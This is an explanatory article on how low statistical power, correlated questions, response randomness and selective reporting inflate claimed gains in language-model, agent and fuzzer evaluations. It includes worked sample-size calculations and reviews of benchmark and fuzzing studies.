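# How low statistical power and selective reporting distort evaluations of AI and security tools, and how to detect it

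## Evaluation scores as noisy measurements

Researchers compare AI systems and security tools by scoring them on tests, such as having a language model answer questions with known answers, running a bug-finding program on a piece of software for a day, or having a group of employees try out a new phishing warning. Each score contains random error, so other questions, another run or other employees would have produced a somewhat different number. Statistical power is the probability that a test gives a significant result when a real difference of a stated size exists, and it tends to be low in small tests. Selective reporting means publishing some results and withholding others because of what they show. Together, low power and selective reporting make published improvements larger, on average, than the real ones.

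Explaining why takes only a little statistics, and one example can carry nearly all of it.

### Two models and 500 questions

Suppose that two language models, A and B, answer the same 500 questions. On 10% of the questions one model is right and the other is wrong. Across all the questions of this kind that anyone could ask, A is better by 1 percentage point, say 81% correct against 80%. Every question then falls into one of four groups, with these long-run shares:

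| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 75.5% | 5.5% |
| A wrong | 4.5% | 14.5% |

The 500 questions are the sample, and the population is everything they represent. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the population as a hypothetical, infinite and unseen pool from which the questions were drawn at random. The effect size is the size of a difference, here 1 percentage point. (Studies with human participants often divide the difference by the spread of individual scores so that results on different scales can be compared. Cohen's d is the best-known measure of this kind.) A tester observes only the difference in the sample, not the true effect size. The standard error is how far apart chance alone typically makes the two.

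To calculate it, score each question +1 if only A is right, −1 if only B is right and 0 if the models agree. The average of these scores is the observed gap. Their long-run mean is 0.055 − 0.045 = 0.01. Their squares equal 1 on a tenth of the questions and 0 elsewhere, so the variance, which is the mean square minus the squared mean, is 0.10 − 0.01² = 0.0999. Averaging over 500 independent questions divides the variance by 500, and the square root gives the standard error:

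√((0.10 − 0.01²)/500) ≈ 0.014, or 1.4 percentage points.

The typical chance error is therefore larger than the advantage that the test is supposed to measure.

This calculation already uses the more favourable method, a paired comparison, in which both systems answer the same questions and only the questions on which they differ carry information. If A and B had each answered their own 500 questions, the standard error would be about √(0.8 × 0.2/500), or 1.8 points, for a single score and about 2.5 points for the difference. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compares the unpaired case to two students who sat different years' exams, where the higher mark may only mean an easier paper. Pairing removes that kind of luck without requiring more questions, provided the tester keeps the results for each question.

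### Which gaps count as significant

A 95% confidence interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which here is plus or minus 2.8 points. If A comes out 2 points ahead, the interval runs from −0.8 to +4.8. The 95% describes how often this procedure produces an interval containing the true value over repeated tests. In *Statistical Reliability of 10 Years of Cyber Security User Studies*, Groß (2020) warns against the common misreading that any particular interval has a 95% chance of containing the true value.

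The p-value is calculated from the same data, but it starts from a null hypothesis, usually that there is no difference. *The ASA Statement on p-Values* (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016), from the American Statistical Association, defines it informally as the probability, under a specified statistical model, of a data summary at least as extreme as the observed one. For a 2-point lead, the p-value is about 0.16, which means that if A and B were equally good, about 16% of such tests would still show a gap of 2 points or more in either direction. According to the statement, the p-value is not the probability that the null hypothesis is true or that chance alone produced the data. It also doesn't measure the size or importance of an effect.

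Researchers conventionally call a result significant when p falls below 0.05. If the models disagree on 50 of the 500 questions, A has to be right on at least 32 of those 50, against B's 18, to reach that threshold. That is a net gap of 14 questions, or 2.8 points. McNemar's test, the standard test for paired right-or-wrong data, squares the difference between the two counts and divides by their sum. A split of 32 to 18 gives 3.92, just above the cut-off of 3.84, while 31 to 19 gives 2.88.

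A is truly better than B by 1 point, and observed gaps scatter around that value with a standard error of 1.4 points. For the test to declare A the winner, the observed gap must exceed 2.8 points, which is about 1.25 standard errors above the true gap. This happens in 10.5% of tests. In about another 0.4%, the gap falls below −2.8 points and the test wrongly declares B the winner. The test's power is the sum of these two rates, about 11%.

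Power increases with more questions, a larger true difference, less variance or a less strict significance threshold. Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, illustrate the effect of sample size with two chatbots, one of which 65% of people prefer. A sample of 100 people detects the preference more than 80% of the time, and a sample of 25 only about 30%. They add that a significant result is not evidence that the experiment had high power.

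The standard values for these quantities are conventions. According to *Error control*, a chapter of Daniël Lakens's online statistics textbook, the 5% threshold goes back at least to William Gosset, who regarded a difference of two standard errors as sufficiently rare. The usual target of 80% power comes from the psychologist Jacob Cohen, who judged a false positive about four times as serious as a missed effect and so paired the 5% threshold with a 20% miss rate. Cohen hoped researchers would ignore his figure whenever they had a better reason to choose another, but they have mostly kept it.

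Low power distorts test results in two ways. First, tests miss real effects. A's advantage fails to reach significance in 89% of tests like this one. Second, the effects that do reach significance are too large, because a win for A is significant only if the measured gap is at least 2.8 points, while the true gap is 1 point. If researchers or journals report only significant results, every reported win for A will be at least 2.8 times the true gap, even if nobody has miscalculated.

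### Where the noise comes from

The 1.4 points combine two sources of noise, which Wang calls data noise and prediction noise. Data noise comes from the choice of questions. Prediction noise comes from the model's own randomness, since language models generate text by sampling and the same model can get a question right on one run and wrong on the next. The variances of the two add up to the total variance. Asking each question several times and averaging the results reduces prediction noise, but only adding more questions reduces data noise.

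How much repetition helps depends on whether the tester wants to score one model or compare two. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, gave 16 models 99 recent programming problems, with five runs per problem under each of two prompts. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems, so even unlimited repetition would narrow the median model's confidence interval by only 14%. Wang compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that prediction noise usually exceeded data noise, so averaging repeated answers helps more. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming questions, Wang estimates that a typical paired comparison needs a gap of about 8 points for significance with one answer per question, but only 2 to 4 points after averaging.

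The two findings are compatible. The 14% is for one model's score, which includes all the variation from question difficulty. Wang looked at differences between models, where pairing cancels most of the difficulty the models share, so randomness in the answers makes up more of the remaining noise. The results also depend on temperature, which controls how random the sampling is. Zhou and colleagues used 0.3, whereas Wang's pattern holds at 0.7 to 1. At 0.2, on a code-reasoning benchmark, data noise was the larger part and the total noise hardly changed.

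Turning off a model's randomness may not make its score more precise. Miller describes a true/false test on which a model's chances of answering correctly are spread evenly between 0 and 1. At temperature zero, each question becomes a certain success or a certain failure, and the variance between questions triples from 1/12 to 1/4. The noise within each question has become variance between questions, which averaging repeated answers to the same question can't reduce.

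The formula also treats the questions as independent, and often they aren't. DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark, has 9,622 questions on 588 passages, and a model that misreads a passage tends to miss several questions about it. Miller found that allowing for this correlation tripled the standard error, from 0.44 to 1.34.

Some noise comes from training and doesn't show up in a comparison of two finished models. Training starts from random numbers set by a seed, so the same recipe with a new seed produces a somewhat different model. When Wang compared models that differed only in their seed, one benchmark showed more significant differences than chance predicts and another showed fewer. A seed can shift the answers to many questions at once, which a standard error computed across questions doesn't capture. This doesn't matter for a claim about one particular model, but a study claiming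 that one training method works better than another has only one sample of each method if it uses a single seed per method.

In security research, the random unit is often different. A fuzzer is a program that finds bugs by feeding software large numbers of randomly altered inputs. Two day-long runs of the same fuzzer on the same target can find different bugs, so the sample consists of runs. In studies of passwords, warnings or phishing training, the sample consists of people, who differ from one another far more than copies of a program do. The definitions above still apply, but the n in the formula has to count independent observations, so a thousand responses from ten participants do not give an n of 1,000.

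### Is the benchmark the whole population?

Some practitioners reject the idea of sampling error for benchmarks. They can argue that the 500 questions are the whole benchmark, and both models answered all of them. If A got 405 right and B got 400, then A is ahead by 1 percentage point, and there is no wider population for an error bar to describe.

This is correct for some purposes. Ye (2026), in *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation*, holds that the fixed set of problems is the proper target when the benchmark itself is of interest, for instance when reporting a score on a published test or comparing two models on exactly those problems. Wang's examples are a driving-theory test with published questions and a list of important open problems. Even then, some uncertainty usually remains. A model's answers can vary randomly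 from run to run, and evaluators who save money by asking only part of a benchmark have to estimate the rest. Wu, Nair and Candès (2026), in *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees*, explicitly treat this estimation as inference about a finite population.

But people seldom use scores this way. A company choosing a coding model wants to know how it will do on the company's own code, and a paper that announces a better method makes a claim about tasks outside the test set. For claims about future tasks, the choice of test questions matters, even if each model always gives the same answer to the same question. In Wang's hypothetical example, one model gets 50 of 100 true/false questions right and another gets 52. With a different 100 questions, either score could easily move by 5.

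The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) draws the same distinction in *New Report*, its February 2026 announcement of guidance on evaluation statistics. "Benchmark accuracy" is performance on the included questions, and "generalized accuracy" is performance on the broader set of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly on the first without differing significantly on the second. Zhou and colleagues found that pooling all runs of all problems gives an interval about twice as wide as it should be for the fixed problems and about half as wide as it should be for new ones. With intervals suited to new problems, 12 of the 15 neighbouring pairs on their leaderboard were statistically indistinguishable.

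A better version of the objection is that nobody drew the questions at random from a larger set. Zhou and colleagues concede this about their own problems, which were the most recent ones available. The objection is fair, but it doesn't justify dropping the error bars. If the questions are unrepresentative, the score may be off by an amount that the standard error doesn't include, so the real uncertainty about future tasks is probably larger than the formula gives.

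### Many tests at once

Suppose a team tests a new model against an old one on 20 independent benchmarks, and the two are equally good on all of them. Each test has a 95% chance of correctly finding no significant difference. The chance that all 20 do so is 0.95²⁰, or 36%, so the team has a 64% chance of getting at least one p-value below 0.05, which it could choose to publicize.

A multiple-comparison correction guards against this by using a stricter threshold. The simplest, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. For 20 tests, the threshold becomes 0.05/20 = 0.0025, which brings the chance of any false positive back to just under 5%.

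According to *Error control*, a claim needs a correction for multiple testing if it rests on at least one of several tests being significant, but not if it requires all of them to be. Separate predictions, each with its own test, don't need a correction either, though readers may doubt that a team really predicted 20 separate things. Leaderboards also involve many comparisons, since even six models make 15 pairs. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) therefore extends the two-model paired test to a single analysis of many models on the same questions.

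Correcting for multiple tests requires knowing how many were run. Wasserstein and Lazar ask researchers to disclose every hypothesis they explored and every p-value they computed, since a p-value picked from an unknown number of attempts is close to uninterpretable. Correction also reduces power. If the 500-question comparison were one of 20 tests, A would need a lead of about 4.3 points instead of 2.8 to reach significance, and the chance of detecting its real 1-point advantage would fall from 11% to about 1%.

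## How small a difference AI benchmarks can detect

In the running example, 500 questions give only an 11% chance of detecting a real 1-point advantage. A tester who is still designing the benchmark can calculate how many questions would raise that chance to 80%. If the benchmark already exists, the tester can instead calculate the minimum detectable effect, which is the smallest true difference that would produce a statistically significant result 80% of the time.

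### McNemar's test and the number of questions

If b is the number of questions that only A gets right and c the number that only B gets right, the McNemar statistic used in the running example is

χ² = (b − c)²/(b + c)

If the models are equally good, each disagreement is like a fair coin toss, so b − c has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of √(b + c). Dividing b − c by this standard deviation and squaring the result gives the statistic, which is why the 5% cut-off of 3.84 equals 1.96².

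The sample size follows from the same threshold of 1.96 standard errors. Because 80% of a normal distribution lies above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its mean, 80% power requires a true gap, Δ, of 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. The standard error is √((disagreement − Δ²)/n), where disagreement is the share of questions on which only one model is right. Solving for n gives

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (disagreement − Δ²)/Δ²

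If the models disagree on 10% of questions and the gap is 1 point, n is 7.84 × 0.0999/0.0001, or about 7,800 questions, nearly 16 times as many as the example has. Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of questions needed, because Δ is squared. If the models disagreed on only 5% of questions, about 3,900 would be enough. Solving the formula for Δ with 500 questions and 10% disagreement gives a minimum detectable effect of 3.9 points.

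*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) proposes that leaderboards publish these quantities, along with the ratio of the number of questions they have to the number they need. In the running example, that ratio is 500/7,800, or 0.06. The paper applies the method to a public leaderboard with 12,032 questions. At 10% disagreement, even a test of that size can reliably detect only gaps of about 0.8 points or more.

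### Power analysis by simulation

Many metrics have no convenient formula. Card and colleagues recommend simulation, which works for any test that a computer can run on made-up data. For the running example, the steps are:

1. Choose the significance test and threshold, here McNemar's test at 5%.
2. Write down the assumed truth. On each question there is a 5.5% chance that only A is right, a 4.5% chance that only B is right and a 90% chance that they agree.
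3. Draw 500 imaginary questions with those probabilities and count the disagreements on each side.
4. Run the test on the counts, and record whether it is significant in A's favour.
5. Repeat thousands of times. The share of significant wins for A is the estimated power.

The second step is the hard one because nobody knows the true gap in advance. Card and colleagues suggest taking the assumptions from validation data (a separate set of questions used during development) or past results, and trying a range of values. In their example, a test with 500 questions, 10% disagreement between the models and a 2-point gap has a power of about 25%. With 2,000 questions, the power rises to nearly 80%. The original 500 would give similar power if the gap were 4 points, or if the models disagreed on only 2.5% of questions.

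They also checked such forecasts on 143 successive submissions to the leaderboard of SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension benchmark. They used validation results to predict which submissions had at least 80% power to show an improvement on the test set. Of the 19 predicted to have that much power, 14 (74%) were significantly better, compared with only three of the other 124.

### What language benchmarks could detect in 2020

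Card and colleagues used these methods for the first broad measurement of power in language processing. Much of it concerns GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests that was then a standard yardstick. They estimated how often a new model would disagree with the best existing one, calculated the minimum detectable effect, and compared it with the average gain in papers that claimed a new record. They also predicted the next gain from past trends. Six of their nine test sets show the pattern (effects in percentage points):

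| Test set | Questions | Minimum detectable effect | Average claimed gain | Predicted next gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRPC (paraphrases) | 1,725 | 1.62 | 0.63 | 0.03 |
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 1,821 | 1.02 | 0.57 | 0.18 |
| RTE (inference) | 3,000 | 1.23 | 3.89 | 1.11 |
| QNLI (question answering) | 5,463 | 0.55 | 1.31 | 0.69 |
| MNLI, matched (inference) | 9,796 | 0.67 | 0.97 | 0.12 |
| QQP (duplicate questions) | 390,965 | 0.11 | 0.36 | 0.08 |

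On MRPC and SST-2, the typical claimed gain was well below what the test could reliably detect. The larger test sets appear able to detect the average claimed gain, but that average includes some large early improvements that later models were unlikely to repeat. Only one of the nine test sets, QNLI, was large enough to reliably detect the predicted next gain.

These estimates depend heavily on how often the compared models are assumed to disagree. For MRPC, the minimum detectable effect is 0.45 points under the most favorable assumption, which is below the average claimed gain, and 2.48 points under the least favorable. Although the 1.62-point figure is also an estimate, it deserves more weight than either extreme because it is based on the actual overlap between the answers of ten strong models.

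Card and colleagues examined 57 claims of improvement from 14 papers, most of which reported no significance test on the test set. They therefore predicted each claim's power from the other comparisons. Only 46% of the claims had adequate predicted power, and about 51% would probably have been significant.

Machine translation needed the simulation approach because its usual score at the time, BLEU, measures the overlap between a system's output and reference translations across the whole test set instead of averaging separate sentence scores. To test a difference, researchers swap the two systems' outputs on a random subset of sentences, recompute the BLEU gap, and repeat this thousands of times to see what gaps chance produces. Card and colleagues simulated the effects of such swaps using four pairs of English–German systems. A typical test set of 2,000 sentences had about 75% power to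 detect a difference of 1 BLEU point.

Studies with human raters had even less power. Of the human-rated comparisons at a major 2019 conference, 69% used 100 items or fewer, and the most common design had three ratings per item. At the high variance found in most of the datasets, a study with three raters and 100 items had adequate power only if the systems differed by at least 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 0.8 points on a five-point scale. Even with low variance, detecting a difference of 0.05 with 100 items took at least ten ratings per item. A realistic simulation of power has to include differences between raters as well as between items, because treating all raters as identical can overstate the power.

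### Very small benchmarks

Running a full benchmark on a large model is expensive, so some evaluators use a micro-benchmark, a small subset meant to represent the whole. Methods for choosing the subset rely on earlier models' results. One method, Anchor Points, groups questions on which those models' confidence tended to rise and fall together, and keeps one question from each group. Earlier work suggested that 10 questions could be enough.

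Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025), in *How Reliable Is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, used the published results of several hundred models to test how well small subsets of a benchmark's questions rank models. They looked for the smallest gap in full-benchmark scores at which a subset put the better model ahead at least 80% of the time. With 10 questions, every method of choosing them needed a gap of at least 3.5 points on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, and at least 6.5 points on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Ten random questions from MMLU, a predecessor of MMLU-Pro, needed a gap of 20 points. With about 250 questions, every method needed a gap of 2 points or less, and random selection did about as well as the more elaborate methods.

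Ranking two models correctly 80% of the time is a much weaker standard than 80% power, because the better model's lead doesn't have to be statistically significant. Under a normal approximation, it requires a true gap of only 0.84 standard errors, compared with 2.80 for 80% power. If a benchmark subset correctly ranks models 2 points apart 80% of the time, the gap would therefore have to be nearly 7 points for a significance test to detect it with 80% power.

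A tiny subset of a benchmark's questions can separate a very strong model from a weak one, which may be enough for a rough impression. But developers often choose between models of similar size and quality. Among 32 models with 8 billion parameters each, Yauney and colleagues found that 51% of the pairs were within 5 points of each other on MMLU-Pro, too close to rank consistently with any 25-question subset.

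A few benchmark designers now choose the size of a test based on the smallest effect it can detect. In *Music I Care About*, Sourada, Vendrame and Hajič (2026) generated tests of music perception in several sizes and drew ten random versions of each. They report a minimum detectable effect of 30 points for 15 questions, 6 points for 300 and 2 points for 1,500. These figures are probably too small for someone who runs only one version, because the significance test behind them pooled all ten. Wang gives a rule of thumb for the standard error of a paired difference, √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the models' accuracy and n is the number of questions. With 300 questions and the roughly 40% accuracy of most models on the music test, it implies a minimum detectable effect of about 8 points.

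### More questions or more answers

When new questions are hard to come by, a tester can ask each existing question several times. Miller extends the sample-size formula to show how much this helps:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (ω² + σ_A²/K + σ_B²/K)/Δ²

Here K is the number of answers per question, ω² is the data noise (from question sampling) that remains after pairing, and σ_A² and σ_B² are each model's prediction noise (from random responses). Repeating questions reduces only the prediction noise. With one answer per question, the three terms add up to "disagreement − Δ²" in the simpler formula.

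Miller's example has 198 questions, with ω² = 1/9 and σ_A² = σ_B² = 1/6. One answer per question gives a minimum detectable effect of 13.2 points, and ten answers cut it to 7.5. (Miller says that the 1/9 assumes a correlation of 0.5 between the models' success rates, but that correlation gives 1/12. Using 1/12, the effect falls from 12.8 points to 6.8, so the lesson is the same.)

After that, more answers per question add little. Even with unlimited answers, the minimum detectable effect would be 6.6 points, because the benchmark would still have only 198 questions. Ten answers to each question require 1,980 responses per model. Using those responses on 1,980 different questions would lower the minimum detectable effect to 4.2 points. Repeating questions is therefore less effective than adding new ones, but it is worth doing when good questions are scarcer than computing time.

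If the model answers with a single token, such as the letter of a multiple-choice option, the tester can read off the probability it assigns to the correct answer instead of sampling repeated answers. This removes all the response variance. It doesn't work when the model reasons at length before answering.

Repetition helps more when the models are similar. The same questions tend to be hard for two versions of one model, which makes ω² small. Wang compared two training runs that started from the same checkpoint, using SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues for models to fix. The standard error from question sampling was about a sixth of the standard error from random responses, so averaging 36 responses would cut the total error to about a quarter. Averaging over five successive checkpoints increased the lead of one run over the other from 1.7 standard errors to 3.5.

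Asking a model the same questions repeatedly doesn't make an unrepresentative set of questions representative, or show how a training method would perform with a different seed. The 1,980 answers to 198 questions are also not 1,980 independent observations, so the calculation of the smallest detectable difference should start from one average per question.

### Agents and reasoning models

Randomness in responses greatly affects the scores of agents, which are language models that use tools over many steps. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) ran 12 configurations of coding agents ten times each on SWE-bench Verified, for a total of 60,000 attempts. Each configuration's best and worst scores were 2.2 to 6.0 points apart, and the standard deviation between runs was typically 1.5 points.

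Runs still varied with the temperature set to zero. In principle, the model then always picks its most likely next token, but rounding and the way servers batch requests still cause small differences. These can grow because an agent's later steps build on its earlier ones. In one case, two runs produced the same first 93 tokens, then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first run searched a single file and put its fix in the wrong place, while the second searched the whole directory and solved the task.

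Each agent needs about 16 × (standard deviation)²/(gap)² runs. The 16 is 2 × 2.80², rounded, with the 2 included because both agents' averages are noisy. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a 2-point improvement takes about 9 runs of each agent, and detecting a 1-point improvement takes about 36. A single run may be enough to detect a 10-point improvement.

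Those numbers apply only to the same 500 tasks. One agent in the study solved 34.4% of them on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs. If the tasks are a random sample of a wider population, the total standard error of a single run's score is √(0.344 × 0.656/500), or 2.1 points. Subtracting the variance between runs leaves an error of about 1.5 points from the choice of tasks, which rerunning the agent would not reduce. Comparing two agents on the same tasks cancels some of this error, but usually not all of it.

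When a company cares about only one job, there is no task sampling, but results vary a lot between runs. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had coding agents improve a program that predicts flight delays, running each of six combinations of agent and model 52 times. The typical standard deviation within a combination was larger than the spread between the six averages. When they compared two agents on the same model using three runs of each, the weaker agent came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time. Separating the agents would take roughly 39 to 113 runs of each, depending on the model. They chose the gaps used in these estimates after seeing the data, so a comparison planned in advance might need more runs.

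Scores can vary even more on more elaborate tasks. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, one agent's scores on the same task ranged from 0 to 0.679, even though the testers reset the software to the same state before each run.

Mathematics tests for reasoning models have a similar problem. Each edition of AIME, an American school competition that developers often use as a benchmark, has only 30 problems, so each correct answer adds 3.3 points. On one such set, the *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) found that repeated runs of one model scored from 30% to 70%, and that runs of OpenAI's o3-mini scored from 70% to 100%. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) gives standard deviations of 5 to 15 points across 20 runs on small mathematics benchmarks. The 15-point figure is more likely the gap between the best and worst runs, because 30 independent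 answers would give a standard deviation of only 9.1 points if each had a 50% chance of being correct, and less at any other probability.

Many developers now average over several responses per problem, which reduces random variation in scores. *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025) measured one model 16 times on AIME 2024, with eight responses per problem. The average score was 27.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.0 points. The share of problems solved at least once in eight tries varied much more, averaging 56.5% with a standard deviation of 5.5 points. *TGRL* (2026), which introduces a reinforcement-learning method, used 16 responses per problem and still found standard deviations of 1 to 4 points on AIME and a similar competition. The paper calls these deviations uniformly small, and reports that its method leads an older one on AIME by 3.0 to 6.9 points.

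Such a lead may well be real on those 30 problems, but it is less clear whether it would carry over to others. Under Miller's assumptions, a 30-question benchmark has a minimum detectable effect of 17 points, even with unlimited responses per question. Two methods applied to the same starting model probably have more closely correlated scores on each problem than Miller assumes, as in Wang's training runs. The true minimum could therefore be much lower, but five repeats on the same problems aren't enough to estimate how much lower.

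Ordinary statistics apply to most hard benchmarks, because models already solve some of the tasks and fail others unpredictably. Terminal-Bench, a well-known test of agents, has fewer than 100 tasks. Some evaluators defend such small benchmarks on the grounds that very hard problems can't be solved by guessing. Wang accepts this defense in the extreme case, where a model solves an important open problem and nobody would object to a sample of one.

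### Related questions and tiny samples

The formulas so far assume independent questions. When questions come in groups, Miller's correction adds a term to the squared standard error:

SE²(clustered) = SE² + (1/n²) × Σ(s_i − s̄)(s_j − s̄)

The sum runs over all ordered pairs of different questions within the same group, where s_i and s_j are the two questions' scores and s̄ is the average score. If a model tends to get whole groups right or wrong, the products are mostly positive and the error grows. If the scores within each group are identical, each group counts as a single observation.

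MGSM consists of 250 school mathematics problems, each in ten languages. Miller found that correcting for this clustering raised the standard error on its 2,500 questions from 0.86 to 1.62 points, which is the precision of about 700 independent questions. On DROP, the standard error tripled, so its 9,622 questions give only the precision of about 1,000 independent ones. The correction changed the standard error by just 10% on RACE-H, another reading test, so testers have to calculate it for each benchmark. The minimum detectable effect grows in proportion to the standard error of the paired difference.

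The normal approximation, which the central limit theorem (CLT) justifies for large samples, is also unreliable for very small tests. If a model gets all 30 problems right, the usual formula gives a standard error of √(1 × 0/30) = 0 and a confidence interval from 100% to 100%. Bootstrapping, which draws repeated samples from the observed results, gives the same interval because every sample contains only correct answers. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) therefore advises against both methods for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. It recommends Bayesian intervals or better-suited frequentist ones. In this example, the Wilson interval, a standard frequentist choice, runs from 89% to 100%. A Bayesian interval that starts by treating every accuracy as equally likely runs from 89% to 99.9%.

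This only partly contradicts Miller, who relies on the theorem for evaluations with a large number of questions. But a paired comparison depends on the number of disagreements, which can be small even on a fairly large test. In the running example, a split of 32 to 18 just passes McNemar's test, with a p-value of 0.048. The exact test, which uses coin-toss probabilities, gives 0.065 and requires a split of 33 to 17 for significance. With five disagreements or fewer, the exact test cannot reach the 5% threshold, because even a 5–0 split has a p-value of 0.0625. Two models that differ on 10% of a 30-problem test disagree on only three problems.

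## How many runs a fuzzer comparison needs

*Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (Klees, Ruef and colleagues, 2018) describes how most modern fuzzers generate inputs. The fuzzer picks a file from a small starting collection, changes parts of it at random and runs the program on the result. If the program crashes, the fuzzer saves the input, because the crash may point to a security hole. If the input makes the program run new code, the fuzzer adds it to the collection and alters it again later.

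Each discovery a fuzzer makes affects what it finds later, so two runs of the same fuzzer on the same program diverge. One run may reach a buggy part of the program in the first hour and produce crashes there for the rest of the day, while another never reaches it. A run that ends with 1,200 crashing inputs therefore still counts as one observation.

### Ranking the runs

Results can be so skewed that a few extreme runs dominate the average. Fuzzing researchers therefore mostly use the Mann-Whitney U test, which uses only the order of the results. To compare fuzzers A and B, the test pairs every run of A with every run of B and counts the pairs in which A did better, with a tie counting as half. The total is U. Dividing U by the number of pairs gives the effect size Â12, which estimates how often a random run of A beats a random run of B. A value of 0.5 means no difference. *PILOT* (2025),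 which presents a fuzzer for command-line programs, gives the usual thresholds of 0.56 for a small effect, 0.64 for a medium one and 0.71 for a large one.

If fuzzers A and B are equally good, every ordering of their runs is equally likely. With three runs each, there are 20 ways to assign three of the six ranks to A. A takes the top three ranks in one of them and B does in another, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value from a rank test is 2/20, or 0.10. *SoK*, a review of fuzzing research (Schloegel, Bars and colleagues, 2024), gives the example of one fuzzer with code coverage of 1000, 1001 and 1002 and another with 1205, 1207 and 1208. Despite the clear gap, the difference isn't significant at the usual 0.05 level. With five runs each, there are 252 ways to assign the ranks, and the smallest possible p-value is 2/252, or 0.008.

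The same counting shows how large the observed effect must be to reach the 5% threshold:

| Runs of each fuzzer | Smallest possible p-value | Smallest significant Â12 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.10 | none |
| 4 | 0.03 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.008 | 0.92 |
| 10 | 0.00001 | 0.77 |
| 30 | far smaller | 0.65 |

Even with 10 runs each, only effects well above the conventional mark for "large" can be significant. Achieving 80% power takes more runs still. A standard approximation for the number of runs of each fuzzer is

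n = (1.96 + 0.84)²/(6 × (Â12 − 0.5)²)

where Â12 is now the true effect. For an effect of 0.71, n is about 30. For 0.64 it is 67, and for 0.56 it is 363.

Schloegel and colleagues suggest permutation or bootstrap tests as alternatives. A permutation test uses the actual values instead of ranks, but it also reshuffles which runs belong to which fuzzer. With three runs per fuzzer, there are still only 20 arrangements, so the smallest possible p-value is still 0.10.

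Because the Mann-Whitney test ignores the size of the gaps between results, it can give a low p-value even when the two totals are close. In *AI-Driven Fuzzing for Vulnerability Assessment of 5G Traffic Steering Algorithms* (2026), 300 runs of a new method found 200 critical failures and 300 runs of the old one found 189. The Mann-Whitney test gives a p-value of 0.002, while the t-test, which compares averages, gives 0.373. The paper gives more weight to the Mann-Whitney result because most runs found no critical failures and a few found many. That is reasonable for skewed data, but a user who cares about the total number of failures found gains only 11 more in 300 runs.

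### From one run to thirty

Klees and colleagues reviewed 32 fuzzing papers from 2012 to 2018. Seventeen didn't state the number of runs, which the reviewers took to mean one. Of the 15 that reported several runs, 12 gave no measure of how much results varied between runs. The other three gave confidence intervals but no statistical test of the difference between fuzzers.

To see whether this mattered, the reviewers compared AFL, then the most common baseline, with AFLFast, a fuzzer derived from it. They used five programs and generally at least 30 runs of 24 hours per setup. On nm, a tool for inspecting compiled code, one AFL run found just over 1,200 crashing inputs and one AFLFast run found about 800. Over 30 runs, however, the median was about 400 for AFL and nearly 1,250 for AFLFast. On gif2png, an image converter, the median was 39 crashes for AFL and 51 for AFLFast, but the difference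 was not statistically significant even with 30 runs of each.

Klees and colleagues asked for multiple runs and a statistical test, but set no minimum number of runs. In *My Fuzzer Beats Them All!*, Paaßen, Surminski and colleagues (2021) read them as recommending the 30 runs Klees and colleagues had used. In practice, according to Schloegel and colleagues, researchers took the advice to mean anything from three to 20 runs.

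Schloegel and colleagues randomly sampled 150 of the 289 fuzzing papers that leading security and software engineering conferences published between 2018 and 2023. Of these 150, 63% used no statistical test and 73% gave no measure of uncertainty. In 55%, at least one experiment had fewer than 10 runs, and 15% applied the Mann-Whitney test to five runs or fewer. The researchers recommend at least 10 runs, and many more when the improvement is small, or a number based on a power analysis done in advance.

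A small number of runs is even less adequate when a paper makes many comparisons. The average paper in the review used 8.9 programs and 3.2 competing fuzzers, which would make about 28 comparisons. If the new fuzzer were no different from the others, one or two of these would probably come out significant by chance. A Bonferroni correction would lower the significance threshold to 0.0018, which the Mann-Whitney test can't reach with fewer than seven runs of each fuzzer.

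Ten runs are enough when the gap between fuzzers is large. *RandSet* (2026), which tests a way to shrink a fuzzer's collection of inputs, used ten 24-hour runs on each program. Several of its p-values are 0.00018, which is what the test's normal approximation gives when all ten runs of one fuzzer beat all ten of the other.

For fuzzers closer in performance, the evidence is mixed. Paaßen and colleagues used 284,000 processor hours to compare AFL variants on up to 42 programs, each with one known bug. AFL and a variant called Fairfuzz clearly outperformed AFLFast after 10 runs, but the three were level after 30. Paaßen and colleagues therefore advise researchers with limited resources to make more runs before making longer ones. However, *Evaluating Feedback-Driven Black-Box Processes via Stochastic Modeling and Simulation* (2026) found that cutting the number of runs from 20 to five barely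 changed its scores and left its conclusions about the fuzzers intact. This suggests that five runs may be enough for a coarse ranking, but it doesn't show that they could detect a small improvement, as most papers proposing a new variant need to do.

### Faults that more runs can't fix

Running a flawed comparison more times makes its result more precise but doesn't correct the flaw. The result can depend on how long the fuzzers run and which file they start from. In one of Klees and colleagues' experiments on nm, AFLFast was ahead after six hours (p < 10⁻¹³), but AFL was ahead after 24 hours (p = 0.0001). With an empty starting file, AFLFast found a median of 1,239 crashes on nm and AFL found 448, but with a small valid file the medians were 24 and 23.

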